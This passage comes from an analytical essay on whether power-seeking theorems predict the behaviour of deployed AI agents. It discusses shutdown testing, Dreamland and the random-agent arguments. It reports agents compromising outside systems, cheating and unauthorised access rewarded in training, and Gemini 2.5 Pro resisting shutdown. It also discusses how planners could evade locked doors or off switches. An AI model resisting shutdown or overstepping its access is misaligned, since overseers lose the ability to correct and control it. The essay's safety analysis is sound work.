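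Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* criticised the narrow scope OpenAI had agreed with the investigators, which excluded how the behaviour arose in training. One also objected that the investigators had no access to the model responsible for 95% of the activity. OpenAI had deactivated that model after the incident. The lack of access matters for the criterion about acting otherwise, because records of one series of events can't show what the agents would have done under different conditions, for example if their instructions had said that nobody would read the record of their actions. Someone would have to run the model again under those conditions to find out.

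In late July, shortly before its own investigation began, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones, including how training and deployment conditions produced the motives behind them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. By then, METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

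OpenAI ran one experiment on deployment conditions, using a test it built to measure how often a model compromises outside systems while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary results, the rate could fall to less than a hundredth of its original level when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products. As with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model's setup greatly affected its behaviour.

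## What the theorems tell us about one deployed agent

OpenAI could measure how often its model attacked outside systems because it had a model to run. Anyone who wants to know in advance what an agent will do has less to go on. The power-seeking theorems are attractive because they need no agent at all, but they prove only the weakest of the three claims in this table:

| Claim | In the small environment | What it depends on |
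|---|---|---|
| Most goals favour a power-seeking policy | Four of the six reward assignments favour going right | The environment has the structure that the theorem requires |
| A given training process will probably produce such a policy | The next agent will probably go right | The process produces policies that serve some goal, and it doesn't favour the goals in the minority |
| This deployed agent seeks power | This agent goes right | Nothing we know about the agent sets it apart from the others that the process could have produced |

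In the last row, "seeks power" has its weakest meaning, which is that the agent's action leads to more power. Counting goals cannot show what goes on inside the agent.

### Before and after reading the table

Suppose an auditor knows that the programmer assigned the rewards 10, 5 and 0 to A, B and C in some order and installed an optimal policy, but he doesn't know the order. If he gives the six orders equal weight, his probability that the agent goes right is 4/6.

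He added the equal weights himself. If A is shutdown and he thinks the programmer wanted an agent that is easy to switch off, he might give a probability of 0.4 to each of the two orders in which A has 10, and 0.05 to each of the other four. His probability that the agent goes right is then 0.2. The vote is still four to two, because each order counts once, however likely it is.

Then the auditor opens the file and reads the entry for the start, which is "go left". The probability that the agent goes right from there is now 0. The figure of 4/6 no longer applies to this choice, because it measured his uncertainty about what the entry was.

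He can still use the count for entries he hasn't read. If the entry for the hall is hidden, two orders remain possible. The agent would enter B under one and C under the other, so each door has probability 1/2.

Reading one agent's table also changes what he expects of the next agent. Suppose he thinks the programmer's company is equally likely to pick orders at random or to try to make its agents go left, and that it succeeds 95% of the time if it tries. Before he reads any table, he gives an agent a 36% chance of going right. After he reads one table that makes its agent go left, the probability that the company is trying rises from 50% to 74%, and the probability that the next agent goes right falls to 21%.

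### What 3,000 tests can show

Nobody can read a large network's policy from its weights like this, so developers run the network in many situations and count failures. Suppose a failure means resisting shutdown, and the agent has no failures in 3,000 independent trials. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean record is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

An agent with a failure rate of about 0.1% would produce a clean record 5% of the time, and an agent with a higher rate would do so less often. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 0.1%. This bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1% that received a million shutdown requests would resist about a thousand of them.

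Fixed weights make test results more useful, because people go on to use the same network that passed. If an agent keeps learning, its policy may have changed within a week of the test. But fixed weights don't make the trials independent. If the agent always gives the same response to the same input, repeating one prompt 3,000 times amounts to a single trial.

The bound also does not cover situations unlike those in the test. If 1% of the situations in real use are of a kind that the test left out, and the agent fails in all of them, its failure rate in use is at least 1%, ten times the bound. Developers can also miss a situation by chance. If it makes up one in 10,000 of the situations they draw from, 3,000 random trials have a 74% chance of missing it.

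The situations that matter most are also hard to test, since developers can't safely give an agent a real chance to take over a data centre. Christian Tarsney argues in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that if agents tend to pursue something by default, it is hard to be very confident that training has removed this tendency until they have had an opportunity to pursue their goals in the real world. For situations that no test has covered, developers have to rely on more general expectations, and the dispute is about whether a count of goals should inform those expectations.

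### Useful things that agents don't pursue

Thorstad names the two halves of Bostrom's thesis. "Goal Realization" is the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of goals, and "Goal Pursuit" is the claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things. He uses his refusal to rob a bank to show that the second claim doesn't follow from the first.

Gallow makes the same distinction in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might fail anyway. Some people have told him that acquiring wealth and technology would cost a superintelligent agent much less. He replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so they are already assuming something about what the agent wants.

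Thorstad also objects that the theorems address the wrong question, a fault he calls premise shifting. A result about shutdown would help explain why people couldn't simply switch off an AI system that was already trying to disempower humanity, but it wouldn't show that any system would try. Having more POWER only means being better placed to achieve one's goals, which an agent might want for a benign purpose such as saving the whales.

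One reply is that an agent that wants to keep its options open will take all the resources it can get. Thorstad, drawing on Gallow, answers that disempowering people might itself close off options, since it leaves fewer agents to interact with. One agent's power also doesn't always reduce another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each of whom would accept any toppings another suggested, so each has complete power over the order. But he thinks power must be at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to one another.

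Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that power-seeking comes in degrees. A state, for example, can seek power without destroying rival states, because it may care at least modestly about the people who live in them. This objection succeeds against treating the theorems as an argument for catastrophe, but it doesn't affect the narrower result that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown.

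### Dreamland

Thorstad's next objection starts from an environment in Turner and colleagues' paper, where an agent can shut down or enter one of two rooms. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other in one step, but it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room. Turner and colleagues' theorem then implies that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland, whatever the discount rate. The states there could be harmless internal processes, such as counting sheep.

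Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with two bad options. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then developers can easily remove the danger by telling their agents about Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would realise that the dream states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy for this answer, but it would require them to stop counting states, which was the reason to expect agents to avoid shutdown.

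Turner's remarks about Pac-Man's "game over" screen suggest that he would accept the result about Dreamland, but that wouldn't make Dreamland a safety measure. Suppose we replace A in the small environment with 98 dream states, and the agent can stay in any of them. The programmer gives B a reward of 1, C a reward of 0.2 and every dream state 0. If we rearrange these rewards among the 100 final states in every possible way, 98% of the arrangements send the agent to Dreamland. But the programmer's arrangement sends it to B, and would still do so with a million dream states.

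Developers usually want their agents to work, so they reward work and not dreaming. Adding dream states therefore changes what most reward functions favour without changing what the developers' agents do. This answers the objection that the danger is easy to remove, but it also confirms Thorstad's wider complaint, because what most reward functions favour did not predict how the programmer's agent would behave.

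### Do rearranged goals matter to the agent?

Thorstad calls his last objection "the motivational inertness of involution", where an involution is a rearrangement that swaps pairs of states. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3, two states in the left room at 2 each, two states in the right room at 1 each, and everything else at 0. This agent shuts itself down. If we swap the values of shutdown and one state in the right room, the agent goes right instead. But we learn little about the original agent from this, because it acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them.

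Thorstad suggests that the rearrangements are supposed to show that the agent was lucky, because a slightly different design or training environment might have given it one of the other sets of values. If so, when developers train many such agents, many of them will avoid shutdown. He doubts that this step from most goals to a training process works for agents that are reasonably good at learning values. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. It isn't just luck that these values aren't reversed. If he could also blackmail her (−150) or murder her (−500), 18 of the 24 ways to arrange the four values would make a crime the best choice, but he would be hardly any more likely to commit one.

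Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this in 2021. They explain in a footnote that "most" weights every member of an orbit equally, although people may be more likely to specify some members than others. They write that, without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking when the theorem's conditions hold, but that we do have prior information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They also caution that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

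These remarks limit their conclusion to the claim about goals, which Thorstad's objection doesn't refute. But in the same discussion they write that average-optimal agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". As a prediction about agents that people will build, this assumes that designers will choose reward functions typical of their orbits. Turner and colleagues say it may be hard to specify reward functions that don't encourage bad power-seeking. If so, the prediction might hold despite the designers' efforts, but the theorem doesn't show how hard it is. Krakovna and Kramar state the missing premise explicitly. They count only the goals that fit an agent's training and assume that training is equally likely to produce any of them.

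Thorstad's answer also depends on training being good enough to teach an agent which outcomes are terrible. He offers reasons to expect this of capable systems, but developers would have to check it for each system. The training runs behind OpenAI's research model had rewarded some cheating and unauthorised access. Anyone who had seen the records of those runs would have had good reason to expect more of this behaviour, without counting any rearrangements.

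### If an agent's desires really were random

Gallow grants what Thorstad disputes. He finds it reasonable to think that an agent trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to have any of countless other desires, but he sets this aside. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires he assumes are a random sample of all possible desires, and asks what she would do if she were rational. He counts an act as convergent if Sia is more likely than chance to choose it, so with n options its probability must be above 1/n. This is a low standard, since an act she chooses 30% of the time from four options would meet it.

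Even so, many one-off choices show no convergence. If Sia has only two acts to choose from, random desires are equally likely to favour either, even if one of them keeps her alive. Some desires also make the supposedly convergent aims a waste of time. If all she wants is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources or improving her own mind would delay her.

With three or more options, Gallow finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose Sia can bring about outcome 1, bring about outcome 2, or toss a coin to decide between outcomes 3 and 4. The strength of her desire for each outcome is drawn independently from the same normal distribution. The value of the coin toss is the average of two draws, so it varies less and is less often the highest of the three. She tosses the coin about 30% of the time and chooses each of the certain outcomes about 35% of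 the time.

He finds two other biases, one towards preserving her desires and one towards choices that leave her more choices later. One critic objected online that one-off choices are irrelevant, because instrumental convergence is about getting into a better position to pursue one's goals later. This is a fair criticism of the results about one-off choices, but the bias towards keeping more choices is about getting into such a position. That bias is also why a patient agent with random rewards usually goes right in the small environment.

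Gallow says that favouring later choices isn't the same as favouring survival, resources or power, though they may coincide in a particular decision. Whether they do depends on the decision the agent faces, and he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to all the decisions it might face. He concludes that the three biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence. In his view, understanding the danger requires "less speculation and more careful empirical work".

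### When power predicts a choice

Tarsney is more sympathetic to the thesis, but he also finds that it often makes no prediction. His "random agent" maximises expected utility, with a utility function drawn from a distribution that meets three conditions. Every rearrangement of the utilities is equally likely, no region of possible utility functions has zero probability, and the agent is almost certain to care about something. He measures power by the range of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) that the agent can choose from.

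If one option offers every lottery that another does and at least one more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If that option extends the range of lotteries in every direction, as extra money or computing power roughly might, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will accept some risk to get it if the risk is small enough. But in real choices, an agent that picks one option over another nearly always gains some possibilities and loses others.

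Tarsney uses an example of this kind to prove that no convergent aim can rank every pair of options. With four outcomes, it works as follows. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. The other lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the rest with 1/6 each. The table gives the best expected utility that two kinds of agent can get:

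| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent rules out the outcome it dislikes, and the hard-to-please agent makes the one it likes more likely. This holds whichever outcomes they are, so assuming that every rearrangement is equally likely doesn't help predict the choice. An observer needs to know how many outcomes the agent likes, which depends on how its developers trained it.

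Convergence is more useful for predicting what an agent will do when the agent has a good chance of absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser can do better, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Suppose an agent values its best outcome at 1 and its prospects without seeking power at 0.3, and a failed attempt would leave it with 0. It will seek absolute power if the chance of success is above 30%. If its prospects without seeking power are worth 0.95, it will try only if the chance is above 95%. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to be of relatively little use for predicting how agents behave in a world like the present one, where nobody can hope for absolute power and pursuing power usually involves risks and sacrifices.

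This makes testing harder. If the agent with prospects of 0.3 never has more than a 5% chance of success in its tests, it will pass all 3,000 of them. With the same frozen weights, it would make an attempt as soon as it saw a 40% chance. The tests would accurately record how it behaves at poor odds, but people are worried about situations where the odds are better.

Tarsney also considers agents with an intrinsic dislike of seeking power. If we know nothing about an agent's preferences, he thinks it natural to suppose that such a dislike is as likely as an intrinsic liking, so agents may still tend to seek power on balance. But developers can try to train an agent to dislike seeking power, and evidence that they have succeeded would be a reason to think the dislike more likely than the liking.

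He doesn't claim that the goals of real agents are anything like random, but he points out that a prediction can be far from certain and still matter. A 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be "more than enough to worry about", even though it would be a poor basis for predicting what that agent will do.

### Turner's change of mind

Turner has come to think that optimal policies were the wrong subject. In an online debate about his theorems, Richard Ngo argued that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided. He said that people designed for maximum reproductive success would probably be born knowing enormous amounts, but that this is irrelevant to how people behave. He compared an optimal table to a cheat sheet, which resembles skill only in very simple cases. Turner replied that the optimal case was a simplified problem worth understanding first.

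Turner later added an undated note to one of his replies, saying that Ngo had been right and that not listening to him was a serious error that greatly reduced the impact of Turner's work. Turner still thinks the theorems reveal something interesting, but about utility functions inside an agent, defined over the concepts it uses for planning, rather than about optimal policies for a reward function.

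On this view, the count covers the ways an agent might score the outcomes in its own model, and the optimisation is the search it performs while it runs. The theorems would then apply to the planner described at the start, which scores A, B and C itself, but not to the agent with the two-entry table, which scores nothing. This view also doesn't require an agent's goal to match the reward function from its training.

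It also suggests an answer to the Dreamland problem. If a planner's model treats all the dream states as one condition, "asleep", they count as one option, however many the environment contains. Someone who thinks a sophisticated agent would see the dream states as alike can therefore still count options, provided they group them by the agent's own concepts.

But this makes the theorems harder to apply to a real network. Researchers would have to show that it contains something like a utility function, identify the concepts that the function scores, and show that the network's search is good enough to find the best option. The experiments on the Sokoban network found plans but not an explicitly represented objective. Even if researchers established all of this, the count would still give every rearrangement equal weight. Once they identified the agent's utility function, they could calculate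 which options it scores highest without the count, as the auditor could after reading the table.

### Measures that change the policy and measures that don't

Developers can intervene when they select a policy or while it runs. The next table compares some of these interventions for two agents that currently go right, one that looks up its actions and one that plans them. Here A is shutdown, and the planner's model includes locked doors and the power supply.

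| Measure | Stage | Agent with the table | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A most highly and select a new policy | selection | its replacement goes left | its replacement goes left if it learns the intended goal |
| Test the agent and reject it if it goes right | selection | works if the test includes the start | works if the agent behaves in the test as it would in use |
| Edit the reward function after deployment, without retraining | neither | no effect | no effect, unless the planner reads the edited version |
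| Lock the door to the hall | execution | it keeps pushing the door | it takes the service passage |
| Cut the power from outside | execution | it stops | it stops, unless it has foreseen this and prevented it |

A test doesn't change the agent, but it belongs to selection if developers use the result to decide which agent to deploy. The theorems are also most useful at this stage. They show that an arbitrary reward function may well favour avoiding shutdown, so a designer has to make sure that hers doesn't. She can also include shutdown requests in training and check how the agent responds to them.

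After deployment, the important question is how this particular agent responds to changes in its situation. Developers can intervene very effectively without altering the weights. A clearer prompt, for example, stopped Gemini 2.5 Pro from resisting shutdown. But such measures work only while developers keep them in place. After OpenAI erased its agents' messages, new agents soon began to communicate again. To remove a tendency that is in the weights, developers have to return to selection by retraining or replacing the model.

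Turner and colleagues consider designers who plan to deactivate their agent if it misbehaves, a measure that acts during execution. Deactivation will work against an agent whose table has no entry for a person approaching the off switch. Against a planner that knows about the switch, it will work only if the planner can't interfere or has no reason to. The designers can keep the switch out of the planner's reach during execution, but whether the planner has a reason to interfere depends largely on the goal it acquired during selection.
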